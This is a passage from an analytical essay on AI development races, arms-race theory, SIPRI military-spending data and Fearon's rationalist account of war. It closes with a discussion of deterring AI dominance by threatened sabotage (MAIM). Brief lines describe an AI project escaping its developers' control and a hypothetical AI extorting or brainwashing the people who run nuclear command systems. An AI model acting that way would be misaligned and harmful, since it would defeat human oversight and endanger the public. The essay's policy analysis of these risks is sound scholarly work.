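These levels of trust are low only because the example uses a hazard rate of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in a single period of racing. Firms that see less danger in racing need more trust to give it up. If the hazard rate were 0.6, the same formulas would require a 38 percent chance that the rival is rational before firms would stop at all.

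The assumption that stopping is irreversible is also strong, since a company can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of restarting could prolong a race, or it could deter a rival from breaking an early agreement to stop.

### How much competition speeds up the frontier

Unlike Fudenberg and Koh, whose periods have no fixed length, Gan models the race in calendar time. Three labs go through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI systems speed up research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard at every later stage, and one year of it at the baseline rate cuts that hazard to 36 percent of its previous level.

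Gan compares the race with a common rule under which every lab uses the same share of its computing power for capability research. That share is chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
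| Labs decide separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates. The others are Gan's own results.)

In Gan's model, a lab's computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a 0.06 percent share is larger than everything the lab owned at the start. Under the common rule, labs mostly wait while chips become plentiful and safety knowledge accumulates. If they can accept a delay of only one year, the risk still falls from 75 to 47 percent, but most of the possible benefit is lost.

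The three labs race because each wants to win the prize and each counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. Gan expresses both effects as a hurdle, which is the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percentage points, because delay only makes the industry's profits arrive later. For a racing lab, ignoring the rest of the hazard adds 0.5 points and competing for the prize adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3.

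Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only the last 39 percent. The first figure therefore doesn't show that the contest causes over 90 percent of the extra risk. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. The average over both orders, 65 percent, is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

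Gan assumed the inputs rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote 50 percent of their compute to capability research. The model therefore takes the 75 percent risk from racing as an assumption, not a prediction, and calculates how much coordination could lower it.

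If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no contest is strong enough to make the labs race at the assumed speed. This is also a working paper by a single author, who used AI software to help derive the algebra and write the code and reports checking all of the output. Its exact percentages deserve little weight.

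Two of its conclusions depend less on those percentages. First, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. Second, faster research can cancel part of any gain in safety. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the racing risk to 54 percent, while the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A common rule with the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

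### When delay adds danger

Delay does not always reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan, distinguishes between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more opportunities to cause harm. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and is the same no matter how long the lab takes to get there.

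A month of delay does not by itself change step risk, but it adds a month of state risk. It also gives safety researchers another month to make all later stages less dangerous. Delay therefore helps only if their work reduces risk by more than the extra month adds.

The case against delay is clearest when time brings no new safety knowledge. In Gan's model, racing labs would then not slow down at all, and a common rule would not slow them down either, because waiting would bring only exposure. A pause might create nearly the same situation if safety researchers had no budget or no access to the relevant models.

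A short takeoff also weakens the case for slowing down. If the same total danger is spread over fewer months, each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous. At the racing pace in an 18-month takeoff, a month of delay removes 10.8 points of accumulated hazard through learning and adds 2.6 through exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4, which cuts the net benefit by almost half, from 8.2 points to 4.6.

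The timing of a pause matters even more. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of the 18-month race. Gan's formulas imply that a short pause lowers the total risk if it starts before about month 16 and raises it after that. A one-month pause about ten days before the end would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 82 percent, because the labs would spend an extra month with extremely dangerous models and have little of the race left in which new knowledge could reduce the risk.

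This last result assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff is complete. Gan suggests that a highly capable AI still under human control might then help to align its successors. If the final model were as dangerous as the one before it, getting through the takeoff faster would not reduce exposure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms never reach such an end point, which is why pausing was always safer than racing on in the earlier illustration. Anyone who argues for moving quickly through the most dangerous stage has to explain why the danger would end afterward.

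The same issue appears in research on economic growth. Gan's companion paper cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is unsafe. Their argument concerns long exposure to existing dangers, so it supports speeding up only if the new technology removes those dangers, or brings the means to remove them, without creating larger ones.

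Persistent danger can also make firms less willing to stop. In a variant of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* model where risk continues after both firms have stopped, a high but constant hazard no longer ends the race. Stopping would not remove the existing risk, so only the additional risk from going further gives firms a reason to stop. Firms that already face a high risk also have less future profit to protect.

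### Safer technology can lead to bolder use

In Gan's model, extra safety effort made labs race faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a similar reaction between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft. Unlike the one-shot model of a race, their paper covers the choice between using a technology now and waiting until one understands it better.

Two states begin with different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, use a cautious version of the technology, or use the most powerful version it can build. Powerful versions are more likely both to win a decisive advantage and to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state at the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without any risk of disaster, so time is valuable in itself as long as neither state acts too soon.

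The draft's first main result is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, two states are only moderately hostile and one is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states hold back while one is ahead, and use only a cautious version if the other catches up. If safety research lowers that chance to below about 17 percent, then in the only equilibrium both use the most powerful version they have, regardless of who is ahead. Total risk can rise because the states use the technology more often, even though each use is safer.

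Once a technology is safe enough, however, further safety improvements always lower the total risk, because the states are already using it as boldly as they can. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when the states are more hostile. Bitter rivals would take large risks anyway, so a safety improvement is more likely to be a clear gain. Modest improvements can raise the total risk when they make a technology just safe enough to tempt states that had been holding back.

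The draft also suggests that close races are not always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind gives up, because even reckless behaviour would be unlikely to bring victory. A state that is behind but still capable, and very hostile to the leader, may gamble on an AI system it barely understands. If it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls. But if the state that is behind is less hostile or weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

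In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a smaller lead always makes the leader less safe when capabilities are public. The difference matters because a policy meant to hold a rival back might make a weak competitor give up, but it might also leave a strong one just far enough behind to become reckless. Stafford and colleagues do not measure which outcome would apply to any actual pair of countries. They also report the lowest-risk equilibrium when there are several, so real states could do worse.

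### Whether transparency helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. These results apply to different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict.

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so nobody can respond when a leader takes more risk to stay ahead of a close rival. Fudenberg and Koh point out this limitation in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms keep watching each other and can change speed at any time. If a firm speeds up, its rival sees this and speeds up too, which removes much of the advantage. If a firm slows down, its rival also sees this and may follow.

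*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that, on balance, public knowledge of military capabilities is less risky than private knowledge in its model, with some exceptions. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. In Armstrong's model, either public or private knowledge could be riskier. The effect in a given race depends on how likely the rivals are to find that they are close.

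Faster information does not always help when rivals can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that hears quickly about its rival's decision loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops first. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. The firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again below about 0.6 periods, because the delay is then short enough for a firm to stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

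This problem arises only within a certain range of trust. When firms know their rivals are rational, faster news removes the danger of endless racing. But the problem suggests that a small improvement in monitoring between deeply suspicious rivals could do harm, even though a larger one could help.

Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and every lab's research moves the whole industry forward, so each lab bears the full hazard its research adds. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Gan notes that real publication would achieve less, because labs release findings late and keep some private, and because foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The result also doesn't account for people who might misuse the published findings, since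 Gan interprets the danger as misaligned AI.

The most useful information for pacing AI development is about what labs are doing, such as whether one has sped up, and it has to arrive while others can still react. Published test scores mainly show who is ahead, often months after the work was done. An evaluator inside a lab could report a change of pace much sooner, but would also reveal how close the competitors are. Such reports could calm the race or intensify it, depending on how quickly other labs received them and whether those labs could still change their plans.

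## Why a military buildup might lead to war

In the models discussed so far, disaster happens because someone built an AI system too quickly, whereas a military buildup is dangerous because a government may decide to fight. Scholars developed the theory of arms races with battleships, bombers and missiles in mind, and none of it depends on AI.

Some researchers think a military buildup frightens rivals and makes war more likely, while others think it deters them. In the historical data, disputes that followed an arms race turned into wars more often than other disputes, but researchers have not settled whether the arming was the reason.

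### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who died in 1953, devised the best-known model of an arms race. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, sums it up in words: each country arms in response to the other's weapons, and the burden of its own weapons holds it back. In symbols,

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The grievances, g and h, cover every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's arms.

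The buildup stops when neither level is changing. Setting both speeds to zero gives

x = (ah + ng)/(mn − ab) and y = (bg + mh)/(mn − ab).

If one country adds a unit of arms, its rival eventually wants b/n more units, and the first country then wants ab/(mn) more in response. If ab is less than mn, each country's increases shrink with every round and the arms race settles. If ab is greater than mn, the increases grow with every round and the arms race continues without limit.

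Suppose m, n, g and h are all 1 and both countries start with no arms. The table shows each country's arms level for two strengths of reaction.

| Time elapsed | a = b = 0.9 | a = b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 periods | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 periods | 9.5 | 191 |
| In the long run | 10 | No ceiling |

A race can also settle at a very high level. With a and b at 0.99, both sides stop only at 100.

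Whether an arms race runs away depends on a multiplied by b, so one country can stop a runaway race by itself. If b stays at 1.1 but the first country lowers a to 0.5, arms levels settle at 3.3 for the first country and 4.7 for its rival. The first country would then have fewer arms than its rival, which its government may refuse to accept.

When goodwill outweighs grievance, g and h are negative. If both are −1 and a and b are 1.1, two equally armed countries disarm if they start below 10 and arm without limit if they start above it. Richardson thought Europe had been close to a balance in 1907 and 1908 and that slightly less arming might have averted the First World War, though few historians would accept such a simple claim.

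Nothing in the equations represents war. One of Richardson's critics objected that limitless spending sounded more like bankruptcy than war. Richardson answered that no arms race had ever bankrupted a country, and that the strain could become so great that people would feel relieved when war broke out. He didn't say how much strain that would take. The model is better supported as a description of spending. PRIO reports some evidence that models of this kind fit the military budgets of rivals such as India and Pakistan.

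### The security dilemma

In Richardson's model, countries react to each other automatically. The security dilemma explains why a sensible government might react that way even if nobody wants a war. Saideman explains in *Why I Don't Study Arms Races* that the dilemma starts because no higher authority protects countries from each other, so each has to look after itself. When one country acquires a new military capability, its neighbours worry about how that country might use it and acquire their own, which may leave the first country less secure than before.

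The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when defence is cheaper than attack and when other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Whether two countries can both be safe depends on how much force an attacker needs to overcome a defence. If it takes two units of force to overcome one unit of defence, a country whose rival has 100 units is safe with just over 50, and both are safe as long as each has more than half as much as the other. If one unit of attack instead overcomes two of defence, a country facing 100 units needs more than 200, its rival then needs more than 400, and no pair of arsenals makes both safe. In Richardson's terms, ab/(mn) is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second.

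Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones matters because governments have to guess at each other's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is aggressive. It expects an aggressive rival to build up with 90 percent probability and a frightened one with 50 percent probability. If the rival builds up, the government should raise its estimate to 31 percent, and if the rival holds back, lower it to about 5 percent. A buildup therefore raises suspicion even when the government reasons correctly, without paranoia or misunderstanding. If a frightened country could buy weapons that were useless for attack, its buildup would not raise this suspicion, because an aggressive country would have little reason to choose them.

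Real weapons are rarely easy to classify as offensive or defensive. The United States plans a missile-defence system called Golden Dome, which will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A rival may fear that the United States could strike first and use this shield to stop any surviving missiles fired in retaliation. The rival may respond by building more missiles.

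Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Jervis's first condition, an advantage for attackers, is therefore better understood as usually making outcomes worse, rather than always.

### Provocation or deterrence

People who think arming provokes war rely on the security dilemma, while those who think it prevents war start from an aggressor's calculations. Suppose a country would gain 100 from winning a war and lose 40 from fighting it, whatever the result. It will attack only if its chance of winning is above 40 percent. If its target arms and cuts that chance from 50 to 30 percent, the country is deterred.

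The same buildup does not prevent an attack by a frightened country, because that country was not planning one. It may even give the country a reason to fight before it falls further behind. This danger is central to fears about a rival's lead in AI.

The effect of a military buildup depends largely on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard response to a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state presents the security dilemma. Governments have to choose between deterrence and reassurance before they know which kind of rival they face, so they can start a needless arms race by trying to deter an insecure state or invite an attack by reassuring a greedy one.

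In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a buildup is the best way for a state to protect itself. He argues that if the state's situation requires a buildup, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives are worse. A buildup that is poorly matched to the situation makes the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely. In a 2010 book, he lists circumstances in which arming can be right for a state that only wants security, including an advantage for attackers, a rising adversary, and new technology that makes a leading power's existing weapons obsolete.

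Historical evidence that arms races make war more likely would show that arming carries a risk, which governments should weigh against what the weapons protect. It would not show that governments were wrong to arm, since a country that expects an invasion may reasonably prefer to fight.

### How often arms races end in war

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. A high score was meant to show that both sides had been arming rapidly at the same time. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

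Later researchers found nothing nearly as lopsided as those figures. Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised the index and the way Wallace counted disputes.

Because the index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, it can hide a one-sided buildup. If one country's spending grows by 12 percent a year and the other's by 2 percent, the product is 24, almost the same as the 25 that results when both grow by 5 percent.

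A more serious problem is how Wallace counted wars. He treated each pair of opposing countries as a separate case, so one war among many countries became several cases. Britain, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary makes six pairs, although their decisions to fight in 1914 were closely connected. Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, counted in this way.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races against different lists of disputes. The table compares Wallace's and Diehl's counts with one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

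| Researcher | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races had no connection with war, a difference at least as large as Diehl's would appear by chance about three times in ten, and one at least as large as Sample's about three times in 10,000. Both calculations treat every dispute as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Sample found a significant positive link with every measure and list she tried, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

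She also found that many arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. A dispute that ends without war can still help lead to a later one. But a longer window also leaves more time for unrelated causes to lead to war, so this finding is stronger evidence that these countries were in danger of war than that their arms races caused the danger.

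Even in Sample's figures, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Richardson similarly found that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars he examined from 1820 to 1929, although he suspected they had missed some.

All three counts also include only cases that began with a dispute, so they would leave out any buildup that deterred an aggressor from starting one. Deterrence may therefore work better than these figures suggest. And most of the cases come from before nuclear weapons, which, according to some later findings, may reduce the danger of arms races.

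### States that expect war arm first

Arms races and war could be correlated even if arming never caused a war, because governments that expect to fight buy weapons beforehand. Researchers call this reverse causation, since the prospect of war causes the arming.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 500 disputes, and in 100 of them both governments have good reason to expect war. War breaks out in 30 percent of those 100 disputes and in 5 percent of the other 400. Suppose also that an arms race comes before 80 percent of the disputes in the first group and 5 percent of those in the second, and that it does not change the chance of war.

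Of the 100 disputes that follow an arms race, the 80 from the tense group lead to 24 wars and the 20 from the calmer group lead to 1, so 25 percent become wars. Of the 400 disputes without an arms race, the 20 from the tense group lead to 6 wars and the 380 from the calmer group lead to 19, so about 6 percent become wars. These rates are close to Sample's 26 and 8 percent, even though arms races have no effect on the chance of war in this example.

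Timing alone cannot show whether a military buildup caused a war. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began to build up their forces in 1996 and went to war in 1998. That timing is equally consistent with the buildup leading to war and with both governments preparing for a war they saw coming.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should do more than ask whether arms races and wars occur together. They called for tests of whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious, and for more studies that follow countries over time. A useful test would compare rivals that armed against each other with rivals that did not but had similar disputes and histories of fighting. Later research has looked at arms races within long-running rivalries, but scholars still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or hostility causes both.

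The two explanations can also both be true. A government that arms because it expects war may alarm a rival that had not expected one, setting off a security dilemma in which each side arms because the other does. Wallace's more modest claim, that an arms race is at least an early warning that a dispute may escalate, survives most of the criticism. Such a warning is useful whether or not arms races cause war. But a treaty that limited arms without settling the underlying dispute would help only to the extent that the arms were making things worse.

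### What countries are buying now

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). It rose by 2.9 percent after inflation, the eleventh annual increase in a row.

| Country or region | Spending in 2025 | Change from 2024, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% |
| Russia (estimate) | $190 billion | +5.9% |
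| Europe, including Russia | $864 billion | +14% |
| Asia and Oceania, including China | $681 billion | +8.1% |

American military spending fell mainly because of a sharp drop in military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor, so the decrease does not mean that the United States was disarming. Outside the United States, military spending grew by 9.2 percent.

Salaries and the cost of current wars can raise military spending even without an arms race, so evidence about motives is more useful than rising totals. Algeria's spending grew by 11 percent and Morocco's by 6.6 percent, and SIPRI attributes both budgets largely to tension between the two countries, which is close to the kind of arms race Richardson described. Japan's spending rose by 9.7 percent, and much of its procurement went on long-range missiles and surveillance, which SIPRI links to concerns about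 China and North Korea. Japan calls some of these weapons counterstrike capabilities, but a neighbour within their range may doubt that Japan would use them only in response to an attack.

Nuclear forces are growing more slowly than budgets. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Country figures from SIPRI (2026) show an increase of 91 for Russia, partly because of a reassessment based on new information. China added about 20 warheads, and India and North Korea about 10 each.

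China's arsenal, now about 620 warheads, is growing faster than any other. Advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States already cite China's new deployments as a reason to deploy more American warheads, although SIPRI notes that even if China's arsenal passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the American stockpile. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Declarations under the treaty had provided official data on both sides' deployments, so each government now has to rely more on its own estimates of the other's.

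Nobody can work out AI's share of military spending from these totals, because SIPRI divides spending by country and region and gives no separate figure for AI or autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one). Secrecy also prevents a reliable figure for the three largest spenders. Russia classified about 79 percent of its National Defence budget in 2025, up from about 73 percent the year before, and the Chinese total is itself an estimate.

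An open budget would only partly show how much a military spends on AI, because AI is usually part of a larger system. The software that guides a missile may be included in the missile's budget. If a $50,000 drone contains $1,000 of software for choosing targets, its AI share is 2 percent if one counts only the software and 100 percent if one counts the whole weapon. Counting all drones would also be misleading, because human pilots fly many of them remotely. SIPRI reports that Russia's use of drones in Ukraine has expanded rapidly, but that does not show how many can attack without a pilot.

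A government's budget for autonomous systems can show whether its spending has risen since last year, provided its definition stays the same, but not whether it is ahead of a rival that hides its spending or defines autonomy differently. A government that cannot see what its rival has may assume the worst. AI's role in nuclear command is just as hard to judge. Kristensen and Korda say AI now contributes to many command and communication systems, probably in supporting roles such as maintenance and training, but they regard the extent of its use as a growing uncertainty.

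### Harm without a decision to fight

Arms race theory is about the decisions governments make out of greed, fear or a mistaken view of the enemy. Its remedies aim to change those decisions by making attack less attractive or defence easier to recognise.

An arms race that settles at Richardson's ceiling counts as stable, but both sides still have weapons that could be launched by accident. Between 2,100 and 2,200 nuclear warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. If the chance of an accidental launch were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26 percent, even if neither government ever wanted war. Richardson's equations don't include this risk, or the failures that can follow when armed forces automate weapons and command.

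The theory is even less useful for understanding unsafe AI development, which can happen without any weapons. Better relations between governments would make AI development safer only if they led developers to slow down or take more care.

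## Why fear of a rival's AI lead might lead to war

A government might start a preventive war because it expects AI to make a rival much stronger and able to dictate terms. This could happen even if the rival's AI were safe and neither side had built a new weapon. But war harms both sides, so two governments that see a shift of power coming should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fear of a rival's lead could lead to war when something prevents such a deal.

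### Why governments miss a cheaper deal

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Rational governments could in principle correct this mistake by comparing what they know. But each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state gets a better deal by looking strong, so its rival has little reason to believe what it claims.

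A strong state may be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Russia would not have believed Japan's claims that its forces were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

### The promise a rising power cannot make

Two governments can also go to war even when they agree exactly on how strong each is and will be. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

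Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war now keeps it for both years. A state has a 70 percent chance of winning the prize by force now but expects only a 20 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, minus the losses the war causes.

The most the rival can offer the state this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the state can expect a share that matches its new odds, about 0.2. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth about 1.2, and the state fights if war costs it less than 0.2.

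Both sides would do better if the state received 0.7 each year, for a total of 1.4, and there was no war. But next year the rival would have no reason to give 0.7 to a state that had only a one-in-five chance of winning by force. The state knows this, so it doesn't accept the offer.

More generally, if the prize lasts n years and the state's chance of winning falls from p to q after the first year, it fights when war costs less than

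np − 1 − (n − 1)q.

| What the state expects | Fighting now, before costs | Best peaceful deal | It fights if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, chance falls to 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Two years, chance falls to 50% | 1.4 | 1.5 | Never fights |
| Ten years, chance falls to 20% | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In the two-year case, the state never fights if it expects to have at least a 40 percent chance of winning next year, so fear of a slightly better rival is not enough to cause war. The state is more willing to fight when the disadvantage would last longer. It will accept losses of up to 42 percent of the prize's total value to fight now if ten years are at stake, compared with 10 percent for two years.

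These figures assume that the rival accepts a share equal to its chance of winning a war. In Fearon's own model, the rival takes everything it can and leaves the weaker state only what that state could get by fighting. In the two-year example, that would be 0.2 minus the cost of a war, or nothing if war costs 0.2 or more. Peace is then worth only 1, and the state fights if war costs less than 0.4.

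The state in this example fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack. German leaders had a similar fear in 1914. Russia's army was growing, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back. Fearon doesn't think this fear produced the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

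### What AI adds

AI makes it harder for governments to agree on who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, and that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. The attacker, like Japan in 1904, could not prove its advantage without showing its rival which weakness to fix.

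Sharing test scores might not solve this, because it is hard to judge what the scores mean for a war, and rivals could still disagree about it. Fearon thought such disagreements might matter more than secrets about military strength. If secrets were the main problem, leaders should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear case of this.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about when the danger is greatest. Kreps thinks it comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. Brundage worries more about speed, and warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its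 nuclear deterrent.

The commitment problem could also get worse because AI might help build better AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers AI systems that take over AI research entirely and make it ten times faster. A decade of progress would then take a year, and the first country to reach that point might keep its lead for years or indefinitely. This is close to the ten-year row of the table, because the rival's position would worsen sharply and stay worse for a long time.

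Some analysts expect any lead to be short, because spies would steal the technology. A short lead would weaken the trailing state's motive to attack, but it would give the leader a motive. Suppose that, in the ten-year example, the state's chance of winning a war falls to 20 percent in the second year and returns to 70 percent from the third. The rival then has an 80 percent chance of winning in the second year and only 30 percent afterward. For the rival, fighting in the second year is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and peace is worth at most 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so it would accept losses of up to 3.8 to make its lead permanent. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, cites Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND paper on preventive attack for the possibility that a state which had already developed AGI might attack to preserve its advantage.

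### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

How much a rival's AI lead would worsen a state's prospects depends heavily on nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to accept whatever terms the rival offers, however far behind it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could take this protection away. It might reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, or find every mobile missile launcher on land. A much better missile defence could then stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They distinguish this from lesser advantages, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact.

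Fearon replied to such fears in a 2025 chapter of the RAND and Pennsylvania collection. He argues that a state without advanced AI would still have many ways to protect its ability to retaliate. It could build decoys and move its launchers at random, since even a superintelligence cannot predict a general's private coin toss. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks. China could put submarines in Qinghai Lake and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. If a rival had a near-perfect missile defence, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory ahead of time.

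The attacker, by contrast, would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse. Suppose it has to destroy 200 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city.

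This calculation is less reassuring if a single weakness affects every target. An AI system that found a way into a country's command network might disable the whole arsenal at once. Much of Fearon's case therefore depends on keeping such networks isolated. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could extort or brainwash the people who run them, though he says nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry.

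Fearon's argument is most convincing about the long run. Countermeasures take time, and he says their speed would depend on politics and organisation. He also accepts that rushing to restore a threatened deterrent could itself be dangerous. Until countermeasures are in place, even a small advantage from striking first could matter in a crisis. In the $100 example, if the side that attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning, each state needs at least $45 to be content with peace, so only splits between $45 and $55 are stable. If that chance is 75 percent, each needs at least $55 and no split is stable. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear strike would remain unlikely, and that the greater risk is two frightened governments in an intense crisis.

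He argues that an AI lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another, though it could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. If governments believed him, they would have much less reason to attack a rival's AI projects. But Mueller points out that decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect the technology to do, whether or not they are right.

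### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent a bid for dominance by making it likely to fail. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that might lead to sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still retaliate. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

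The threats would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centre itself. At the highest level, a state would threaten things unrelated to AI.

In the worked example, sabotage would stop the balance of power from shifting. If the weaker state can always disable its rival's project, its chance never falls to 20 percent, and it has no reason to fight this year. The threat of sabotage would also slow both sides down, because neither would gain from rushing to build something the other would destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage a rival's project either because the project could escape its developers' control and endanger everyone, or because it could stay under control and endanger everyone except its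 owner.

Hendrycks and colleagues' case depends on AI projects being easy to damage and hard to protect. Data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one and would push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. They recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres by putting them underground, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

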